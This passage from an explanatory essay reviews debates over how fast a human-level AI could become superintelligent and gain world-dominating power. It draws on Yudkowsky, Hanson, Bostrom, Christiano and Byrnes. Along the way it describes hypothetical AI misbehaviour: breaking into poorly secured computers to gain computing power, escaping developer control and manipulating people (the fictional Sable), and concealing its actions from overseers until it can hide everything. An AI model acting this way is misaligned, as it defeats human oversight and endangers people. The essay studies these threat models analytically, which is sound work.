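# Intelligence explosion timescales: could a human-level AI become far more powerful than the world in weeks or hours?

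## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). It would begin when AI systems become good enough at AI research to produce better AI systems, which then do the research better still. Writers usually call this loop recursive self-improvement. Most measure the length of the explosion from human-level AI, meaning an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a skilled person can. Some measure to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and others to the moment when an AI dominates the world. This period is called the takeoff, and estimates of its length run from minutes to centuries.

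The best-known short estimate comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that AI development is likely at some point to produce a "fast, local increase in capability", or "foom". Fast meant "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and would quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades. This would probably include molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of machines that place molecules precisely and can build copies of themselves.

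Yudkowsky qualified the claim within ten days. Hanson had summarized it as a single AI growing in about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, and guessed that this meant about sixty doublings of capability, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky thought that was too much growth for one week. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it had nanotechnology, then more growth. The weeks or hours therefore cover only the time after the critical point. The next day he added that the core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if the foom took two years. So he expected weeks or hours, but a couple of years would be enough for his conclusion if one AI were still ahead of everyone. Evidence against the faster timescale may not rule out this weaker condition.

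The thought that machines would overtake people quickly is much older. Alan Turing wrote in 1951, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes this passage as the basic argument of the subject. Good did offer a date, since he thought the machine more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century, but the argument contains no speed. It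 works equally well whether a round of redesign takes an afternoon or a decade. (Ray Solomonoff's doubling model of 1985 was an early attempt to fill that gap.)

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added dates and timescales to the claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and expected it to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes without obvious precursors. A timescale of hours had therefore already been proposed when Yudkowsky defended it against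 Hanson.

### Three intervals

A claim like "an AI could take over the world within a week of reaching human level" conflates three lengths of time. The first is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The second is the time from superintelligence to power in the physical world, where an AI needs factories, laboratories, money and often somebody's permission. The third is the lead, the time by which the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival.

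The time an AI takes to become superintelligent can differ greatly from the time it takes to gain physical power and from its lead over rivals, as an invented case shows. A company's AI matches the company's engineers on 1 March, and by 20 March it is better than the best humans in every field. One of its first products is a design for a chip factory ten times as productive as any in existence. The factory still needs a site, a power supply and machine tools with a two-year waiting list, so it opens four years later. The climb in intelligence took 19 days, while the first large gain in physical power took more than 1,400. If a rival's AI makes the same climb five weeks behind, that gap is longer than the climb but very short compared with the building time, and the company has had a superintelligent competitor for almost four years when the factory opens. If the rival is five years behind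 instead, the company might end up with no competitor at all.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that last outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Yudkowsky's claim holds only if all three intervals favor the AI. He expected both the climb and the step into the physical world to be quick, with the AI ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver in 72 hours. Hanson mostly questioned the lead. He wrote that the key issues came from a timescale "so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times", since such a growth spurt is over before rivals can copy it or anyone can intervene. When Yudkowsky allowed that a foom might take two years, the argument turned to secrecy and was hardly about how fast an AI can improve. Hanson answered that an AI that became visible after one year would give the world a year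 to destroy it, and Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

### What "fast" and "slow" measure

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky's "weeks" fall between fast and moderate. The research project AI Impacts points to a more serious problem, which is that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. Without agreed criteria for when a takeoff is complete, its length is hard to measure.

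The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require measuring intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would require much faster growth than today's. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 per cent, roughly the world's recent pace, takes more than 23 years to double. AI Impacts searched the historical record for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and none after 3000 BC.

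Bostrom's scale and Christiano's test can give opposite labels to the same forecast. Suppose an AI takes two years to go from human level to superintelligence, and businesses adopt it so late that world output grows at its old pace until the end and then doubles in twelve months. This is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale and a fast one by Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that this could happen if AI drives only a small part of the economy until it is close to transformative, because gradual technical progress would then show up as a sudden jump in output. Suppose instead that ordinary AI products double world output over four years, and a new system then goes from human level to superintelligence in three days. This takeoff is fast on Bostrom's scale and slow by Christiano's test.

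This is because the definitions time different things. Bostrom's times the growth of a machine's abilities. Christiano's times the growth of the economy, so AI counts only after people have put it to work, and the definition covers much of the second interval as well as the first. Neither definition measures the lead. A forecast can be checked once it gives a starting point, an end point and a number of days or years, and the labels then add little.

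### Bostrom's rule for the rate of improvement

Bostrom also offered a rule for what sets the speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether it comes from human researchers or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, or how much effort each further gain costs. With invented units:

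When humans do the research, power is 10 and recalcitrance is 5, so progress is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 points a month. When the AI joins in, power rises to 40 and recalcitrance to 20, so progress is still 40 ÷ 20 = 2 points a month.

Effort has quadrupled, but progress is no faster because the remaining problems are four times as hard. If recalcitrance had stayed at 5, the rate would have risen to 8 points a month. Much of the dispute over takeoff is about which of these would happen.

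Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise in two stages. First, interest and money would flow in once AI reached human level. Later, the system would pass what he called the crossover, after which its own work would account for most of its further improvement and each gain in intelligence would add to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from that point. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent about 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its labour, and its next improvements would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to produce an explosion, but it would be much stronger at a company whose products did nearly all the work of its staff.

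Bostrom's judgements of recalcitrance varied with the route. He thought it was high for organisations, since a vast effort makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. For AI he thought it might be very low, if progress depended on a single missing insight, or if a new human-level system could gain a great deal at once by reading the internet or running on more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. A commenter on the reading guide objected that an AI would probably have used up these easy gains on its way to human level. The development of language models supports this objection, at least for reading, since they took in much of the internet while still far below human level at most work.

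*Superintelligence 6* describes the rule as true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever number makes the equation balance. Bostrom also gave no unit for intelligence, so the quantities can't be measured directly. Any prediction from the rule therefore depends on the assumptions people add to it. According to the guide, the most controversial assumption in the chapter is that strong progress before the crossover either becomes explosive by itself or means that the crossover is near. The guide's author did not find the argument convincing.

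### Where "human-level" lies

All of these timescales need a starting point, and the usual one, human-level AI, has become hard to locate. The systems of late 2026 exceed experts in some fields and fail at ordinary tasks in others. Depending on which ability one picks, AI passed the human level years ago, is passing it now, or has yet to reach it. The term "human-level" suggests a single scale on which a machine passes the village idiot and then Einstein. Hanson asked in 2008 whether a single "smarts" parameter could summarise most of the capability of diverse AIs, and the uneven abilities of these systems give good reason to doubt that it could.

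In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat artificial general intelligence, a common near-synonym for human-level AI, as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. They also distinguish demonstrating a capability from deploying it, and both from transforming society. Forecasts vary greatly with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

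The vagueness of "human-level" affects the measured length of a takeoff as well as its date. Under a strict standard, an AI counts as human-level only when it has caught up with people at the last thing they do better. By then it is far ahead of them at nearly everything else, so superintelligence follows almost at once and the takeoff looks short. Under a looser standard, such as matching people at most economically valuable work, the takeoff starts earlier and the same history looks long. Yudkowsky used a narrower starting point than either, the moment when an AI can improve itself strongly and sustainably. He expected this to happen by the time an AI was slightly beyond human level and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. This marker is more useful for judging speed, because an AI that cannot yet load a dishwasher or run a shop may still be able to do AI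 research.

There are three broad positions on the takeoff. Yudkowsky expects one AI to rise from roughly human ability to dominance over the world within weeks or hours. Others expect the same rise to take months or a few years. Hanson and those who agree with him expect no single AI or project to outgrow the rest of the world combined, even if AI as a whole improves very quickly.

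## The case for hours or weeks

Yudkowsky argued for a takeoff lasting hours or weeks in three blog posts during his debate with Hanson and in a longer paper five years later. "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" (Yudkowsky, 2008) listed ways in which ability can jump. "Recursive Self-Improvement" put those jumps inside a feedback loop, and "Hard Takeoff", posted a day later, added the effect of a sudden gain in computing power. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the case in terms of investment. An AI uses its thinking to improve itself, and the question is how much extra thinking it gets back and how soon.

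Put together, the argument has seven premises:

1. Human intelligence is far below what is physically possible, so an AI has a lot of room above the human level.
2. Getting smarter does not become drastically harder near that level. Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from human evolution and from the gap between humans and chimpanzees.
3. An AI can redesign the algorithms that do its own thinking, which people cannot do to their brains.
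4. Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar worth, and this continues until the AI is far above humans.
5. Each round of improvement is short, because the AI can rewrite software or get hold of existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.
6. A superintelligence can turn thought into physical power quickly, for instance through molecular nanotechnology.
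7. The gains stay inside one project long enough to make its lead decisive.

The short timescale comes from premises 4, 5 and 6. An AI with much room to improve and full access to its own code could still take fifty years to become very intelligent if improvements rarely led to others, or if each round of improvement lasted a year. Premise 6 covers how long a very intelligent AI would then take to gain control. The last premise is about who ends up with the power, and has little effect on the timescale.

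Yudkowsky illustrated premises 4 and 5 with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky therefore called the hard-takeoff case "prompt supercritical", though he warned that he was not arguing by analogy. The comparison still shows how a sceptic could accept that AI improvement feeds on itself and yet expect it to take years, if every round has to wait for something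 slow.

### Why not a middling speed?

In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky also argued against intermediate speeds. He wrote that when a system's output becomes its input, the process should either die out or accelerate rapidly. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, can process its own code once, become perhaps 50 per cent faster, and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved itself for a few rounds and then stalled. On Yudkowsky's argument, a system somewhat past that point should accelerate rapidly. Steady improvement at a pace people find comfortable would require returns that diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

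Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* says that no mathematics can predict the course of a takeoff, so one commenter asked how he could expect it to take an hour or a day and rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cannot predict an asteroid's path can still estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he argued, human timescales are a small part of a very large range, so an AI will probably develop either faster or slower than that. The commenter replied that people do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and that it depends on the human economy for parts for some time after that.

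The commenter's argument was stronger. Ten years is about 120 times as long as a month. How likely a process is to take between a month and ten years depends on how one spreads probability over all possible speeds, and Yudkowsky offered no way to do that. By 2013 he was also less definite, writing that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds".

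### Insights

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus is the standard example. He contrasted this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until these special cases cover almost everything in their environment, so general addition never evolves. A person who understands addition can handle all the cases. If intelligence depends mainly on a similar insight, the programmers or the AI that finds it could jump ahead of everyone who hasn't. Yudkowsky expected a particularly large jump when an AI becomes able to do AI theory as human researchers do.

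Hanson agreed that insights exist but thought that many are small in scope and very few are large. In a 2010 post he compared minds with cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people have organised themselves on it, yet nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and build one worth many times more. A city works well because a great many details are right. Hanson thought minds were similar, with parts so interdependent that they improve best gradually.

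The comparison is persuasive about finished minds but less so about the procedures that produce them. A trained neural network is full of interdependent detail, but a short training program creates that detail, and a better program could create better detail throughout. The two men were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky still needed a reason to think that one such improvement would be enormous, or that several would come in quick succession. He conceded that repeating an insight doesn't produce a further gain. Nobody can reuse Newton's steps to get a calculus that is twice as powerful.

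### An AI that rewrites its own thinking

"Recursive Self-Improvement" divides problem-solving into levels. The lowest is a concrete task, such as building a bridge. The next levels up are the knowledge the task needs, such as a theory of gravity, and knowledge about how to discover things, such as the scientific method. The brain's algorithms are above those, and the top level is whatever designed them, which for humans was natural selection. Civilisation has greatly improved the lower levels while the brain has stayed nearly the same.

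An AI can improve how its own mind works in the course of ordinary programming work. Suppose somebody asks it to write a better method than X for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI uses X for its own memory. If it succeeds, it can install the new method and use its better memory on later tasks, including improving its memory again. Hanson answered that earlier kinds of growth had also opened new channels for growth, and that the issue is how similar those cases are to this one. Yudkowsky thought that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code were too different for the old trends to carry over.

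A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised a more technical problem, which later developments in AI have made more important. He expected a working AI to have a fairly small core of code, which its makers would already have optimised well. Its mind would consist of a huge number of learned connection strengths that the AI could not understand much better than people understand their neurons. The large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents are built in roughly this way. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that can write a better AI completes the feedback loop of improvement whether or not it edits its own code.

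Under that reply, the loop still works, but each cycle takes longer. A program can replace its memory routine in seconds, but getting a much better large language model usually means training a new one, and a large training run takes weeks or months. Some improvements come faster, such as better tools, extra training of an existing model, or software that runs the model more cheaply. A takeoff could happen in hours only if these faster changes were enough for most of it. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of the short timescale, describes a takeoff within days or hours as improbable. One commenter on that post expected software alone to deliver about a hundredfold improvement over 6 to 12 months before slow and expensive hardware changes became necessary.

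### Speed and copies

A neuron fires perhaps 100 or 200 times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky illustrated why this matters by counting how many steps can happen one after another. If people had talked without pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A single processor of 2013 could carry out about a hundred trillion steps in a day. Each step is very simple, and a thought may need a great many of them. But if an AI could think efficiently on such hardware, it could do a great deal of thinking in a day.

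Copying would also let AIs share skills quickly, whereas people pass them on slowly. Yudkowsky's example was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. A team of AIs could have copied its best player's skill to every member and shared complete trains of thought, while the humans could communicate only in words. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov read the other side's online discussion during the game, which weakens the example.

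By 2013 Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware. He also accepted that fast thought can end up waiting for slow equipment. Astronomers who think twice as fast do not get twice as much telescope time, and particle physicists still have to build accelerators. But he observed that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers' brains limit the work more often than instruments do. This is a fair point about human researchers, but it applies less to a laboratory where thinking is a million times faster, since instruments would then be the bottleneck almost everywhere. Yudkowsky's answer was that a clever AI would work on getting faster instruments, though he granted that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm.

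### A thousandfold gain overnight

A hardware overhang is a stock of existing computers large enough to run a new AI design far faster, or at far greater scale, than its first version. With an overhang, an AI could grow by moving onto existing machines. *Hard Takeoff* describes a hypothetical AI on a thousand processors that is improving so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take fifty years. It then gains computing power by breaking into poorly secured computers across the internet, or by legally renting a very large number of them.

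Suppose an AI goes from a thousand processors to a million overnight. If its speed rises in proportion, work that would have taken it fifty years will take about 18 days.

| Assumption | Speed-up | Time for the fifty years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Speed rises in proportion to computing power | 1,000 times | 18 days |
| As above, but a tenth of the work cannot go faster | about 10 times | 5 years |
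| 10,000 times the computing power gives 10 times the speed | 5.6 times | 9 years |

*Hard Takeoff* offers the last assumption as a possibility for an AI of middling sophistication. Under it, speed rises with the fourth root of computing power, so 1,000 times the computing power makes the AI about 5.6 times as fast. In the second row, the AI must spend five of the fifty years waiting for laboratory results, deliveries or other people, so no amount of computing power can bring the total below five years.

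The AI certainly gains room overnight for a thousand copies of itself, each as fast as the original. The copies can test a thousand ideas at once or read a thousand textbooks, but they cannot test an idea that depends on the result of an unfinished experiment. The new processors are no faster than the old ones, so a calculation whose steps must run in sequence takes as long as before. The extra computers also do not provide measurements of the world that nobody has made yet.

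Even the first row doesn't produce a takeoff in hours. The AI would need to work about 2,600 times as fast to fit fifty years into a week, and about 18,000 times as fast to fit them into a day. Yudkowsky's case depends on a further effect. Every later improvement to the code runs on a thousand times as many processors, so it is worth more and may lead to more improvements, much as adding more of the same bricks can make a pile of uranium critical. The overnight gain could push k from just below 1 to above it, and the table's figures would then describe only the start of the process. Otherwise, the AI has had one large boost and continues at its new speed.

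Yudkowsky acknowledged that the first advanced AI might already be running on a large share of the available computers. This is closer to how AI has developed, since the leading companies train their models on some of the largest computer clusters. An AI that occupies 100,000 specialised chips would need 100 million to have a thousand times the computing power, and that many are unlikely to be idle. One form of overhang remains, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If training used 100,000 chips and a copy needs eight, the company can run 12,500 copies as soon as training ends.

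### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a result that looked like a small-scale takeoff. Its program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reported that after 36 hours of training AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0.

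Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. It was stronger than its predecessor, with a simpler design and without the centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and many specialised components to matter more than the basic design. Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far better than them in only about two years, without any AI rewriting itself. This suggested to him that something like a foom might not need self-improvement.

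Hanson replied that playing a board game is a narrow task. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was a powerful new one, but he saw no reason to think it was the last or nearly the last tool needed for human-level AI.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three days of training, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, this comes to some twelve years of continuous play, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running roughly 1,500 games at once. This was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine the winner immediately. AI research has no such simulator, and finding out whether a new design is better generally means training it. AlphaGo Zero is therefore weak evidence about how quickly an AI could learn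 to do research, though it is good evidence that progress doesn't naturally stop at the human level, at least in Go.

### Byrnes and the brain in a box

The strongest recent argument for a sudden takeoff is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes agrees with much of Yudkowsky's picture but doesn't think the AI would have to improve itself. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually discover a different, brain-like learning algorithm that needs very little computing power and very little further work.

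Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a fairly small genome, so the algorithm can't be extremely complicated. Yet this single design, unmodified, learned to farm, do science and build rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks their developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

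He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch with a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects another 0 to 30 person-years of research to bring it to superintelligence. In the forecast *AI 2027*, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train such a system, and people might have no time to use weaker versions and get used to them first.

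Byrnes argues that an algorithm this valuable could still be undiscovered, even though one might expect somebody to have found it already. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly and years later than they could have, but he gives examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote. He argues that a proof might be short and elegant in hindsight and still be very hard to find.

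The most substantial reply to *Foom & Doom 1* came from a commenter who expects a slower takeoff. The commenter argues that people will have incomplete, less efficient versions of the new approach before anyone has a complete one, and can combine these with existing AI, so the improvement should appear in stages. Byrnes's post partly answers this. In his view, today's simulations of the cortex are toy models with no practical use, so the early stages already exist and nobody pays attention to them. The strength of this answer depends on how useful a partly correct version would be. Partly correct learning algorithms have often been useful, unlike a partly correct theory of flight, which produces machines that don't fly.

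Others disputed the evidence from the brain. One commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's opinion that current AI has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, perform about as well but not clearly better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another commenter thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing, and that language models lack an equivalent of the older regions beneath the cortex. On this view, human-level AI would be a language model with some additions. Another objection was that Byrnes's crucial claim, that human-level AI will arrive suddenly from a small group few people are watching, rests on his intuition.

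Several readers doubted that Byrnes disagrees with people who expect language models to reach human level, since in both cases AIs would acquire new skills without human help. He answered with the example of running a restaurant. To teach an AI to do this, language model researchers would probably train it on emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No human restaurant owner has ever needed either. Gathering such data can be slow, expensive or impossible, so an AI that learns on the job would spread through the economy much faster.

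Byrnes also disagreed that language models will discover the new approach themselves. He expected them to help researchers in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. This now looks like the weakest of his answers. In 2025 a commenter who works with mathematics reported that o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, failed more than 95 per cent of the time when asked for a nontrivial proof, but AI systems have since become far better at mathematics. Systems that can help with original research may well contribute to finding a new learning algorithm, and the takeoff would then start in a world that already has very capable AI.

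Even if Byrnes is right about everything else, his figures don't imply a takeoff within hours. Thirty person-years of research would take a team of ten three years, or a team of a hundred nearly four months. The finished system would then have to learn, and he suggests that a superintelligence could fit months or years of subjective study into a day. If a new system needs twenty years of experience, roughly as a person does, and gets through one year a day, learning would take twenty days. These numbers allow a takeoff in weeks if the last piece of research is small.

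### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have goals that nobody intended and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They say an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, we can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. They consider the speed and route of AI development similarly hard to predict.

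The book's argument therefore no longer depends on a takeoff within hours. In its fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and gains power over a much longer period, partly by manipulating people. The online supplements discuss whether AI could cross a threshold and improve abruptly, but the book's conclusion does not rely on this. The argument does require that an AI at some point become able to defeat humanity, and that the safety methods that worked on weaker systems fail on that one. Both could be true after ten years of gradual progress.

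Speed still affects how convincing the second condition is. If AI improves over several years rather than a weekend, researchers can study a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, and correct their methods as they go. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the decisive test would still come only once, because a failure at that stage would leave nobody to learn from it. Their opponents have a better reply to this if takeoff is slow.

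### A small team that nobody notices

The original scenario assumed that AI would have few visible effects before it reached roughly human level. Yudkowsky often said that real AI would probably come from a small group, a view that Paul Christiano has specifically criticized. The 2013 version also allows for a project run by a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government. But every version assumes that the world has changed little by the time the AI starts to become rapidly more capable.

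Large language models have made this much less likely. Large companies developed them at enormous expense, in data centres visible from the air, and hundreds of millions of people were using them while they still made elementary mistakes. Governments and investors follow each new release. A system that took off now would have competitors, and people would already be using AI for programming, science and computer security. The poorly defended internet described in the 2008 posts would be harder to take over if defenders had used AI to find its weaknesses first.

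AI designs have also become more alike. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought a local takeoff more likely partly because AI projects used such different designs that an improvement to one would be of little use to another, though he accepted Hanson's argument that this might change. It largely has, because most leading language models are now variants of the transformer, and a technique that works in one company's model often works in another's.

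None of this rules out a rapid rise in power. An AI could be famous, profitable and closely watched when its improvements begin to multiply, and its fame would not slow down changes to its software. The public history of language models is mainly evidence against a surprise and against one project having a large lead over its rivals. An unnoticed team could plausibly get there first only if, as Byrnes supposes, the AI everyone is watching is the wrong kind to produce an intelligence explosion.

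## The case for months or a few years

A takeoff can be very fast without any sudden jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. People who hold this middle position expect each AI system to be a little better than the last, but they still expect AI to go from human level to superintelligence in only months or a few years.

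### The slightly worse AI

Paul Christiano made the main argument for continuity in the essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) and a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before anybody builds an extremely powerful one. He also argued that the weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. Weaker systems should therefore have transformed the economy, science and military power by the time superintelligence is within reach. Christiano thought that people who expect a sudden takeoff imagine a world much like that of 2018, except that one group is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

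Competition makes it reasonable to expect that somebody will build the weaker version. Christiano argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transforms it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Sudden leaps are more likely in fields where few people have spent much money. He suspected that this was why Go programs improved so quickly, since a large team at DeepMind had taken over a problem from lone programmers.

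He answered most arguments for a jump by arguing that a weaker version will come first. A mediocre self-improving AI, which improves itself more slowly, will precede an excellent one, and AI that businesses take a moderate time to adopt will precede AI they can adopt at once. He saw no reason to expect a single missing insight. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern.

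Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff, that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, allows faster growth than it might seem to. A comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can replace human labour completely and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output, so the total had already doubled and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and no four-year doubling would have come first.

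### Technologies that do nothing until they work

Yudkowsky replied to the essay point by point in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. He accepted that a weaker AI would come before the powerful one but denied that it would have nearly as much effect, and he cited earlier inventions as examples. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane were not slightly slower aeroplanes. Nobody released a currency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions.

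The threshold matters most for self-improvement. Yudkowsky again compared it to a nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows at 1.001. He therefore thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or even an hour, before an excellent one, while Christiano's argument needed a gap of years.

Other thresholds lie outside the AI. An AI that can hide only 95 per cent of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. Governments and businesses also hold back useful technology. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little when trials and approvals take most of the time. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about its usual rate until an AI that needed nobody's permission ended the world.

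Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how steady progress could look sudden with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper about a benchmark in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

Yudkowsky's Bitcoin example is weak. A currency is valuable largely because other people use it, so Bitcoin's success shows little about whether the technology improved smoothly. His reactor example is much better, but it supports only an abrupt start to growth, since the reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly once it had crossed the threshold.

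Christiano's reply concentrated on the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. At some point AI will make the whole field, people and machines together, twice as productive at further AI research. If AI is improving gradually, it reaches that point when its contribution is about as large as the humans', so the pace is still close to a human one. He estimated that AI would then take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as useful again. Elsewhere in the exchange he gave a faster example, in which the next doubling of research speed takes six months and the one after that takes three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the series adds up to a year:

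| Research speed compared with humans alone | Time left before the series ends |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 4 times | 6 months |
| 16 times | 6 weeks |
| 128 times | 6 days |

Physical limits would stop any real process before it reached the end of this series, but the table shows how the two men could agree about the final week and disagree about the year before it. Christiano expected people to see research speeding up for many months, with time to react. But he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research for some time and then changed their minds.

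Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. Around the time of the exchange, he put the chance that output would double in one year without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30 per cent, and the chance of something like the world Yudkowsky imagined at 10 to 20 per cent. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

He also predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually until they greatly sped up programming. He expected investment in AI to reach the trillions, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Coding tools have since improved in roughly this way, and investment has grown enormously. But growth in world output has not sped up, and Yudkowsky's expectation on this point has been more accurate so far.

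### How better software could lead to more of it

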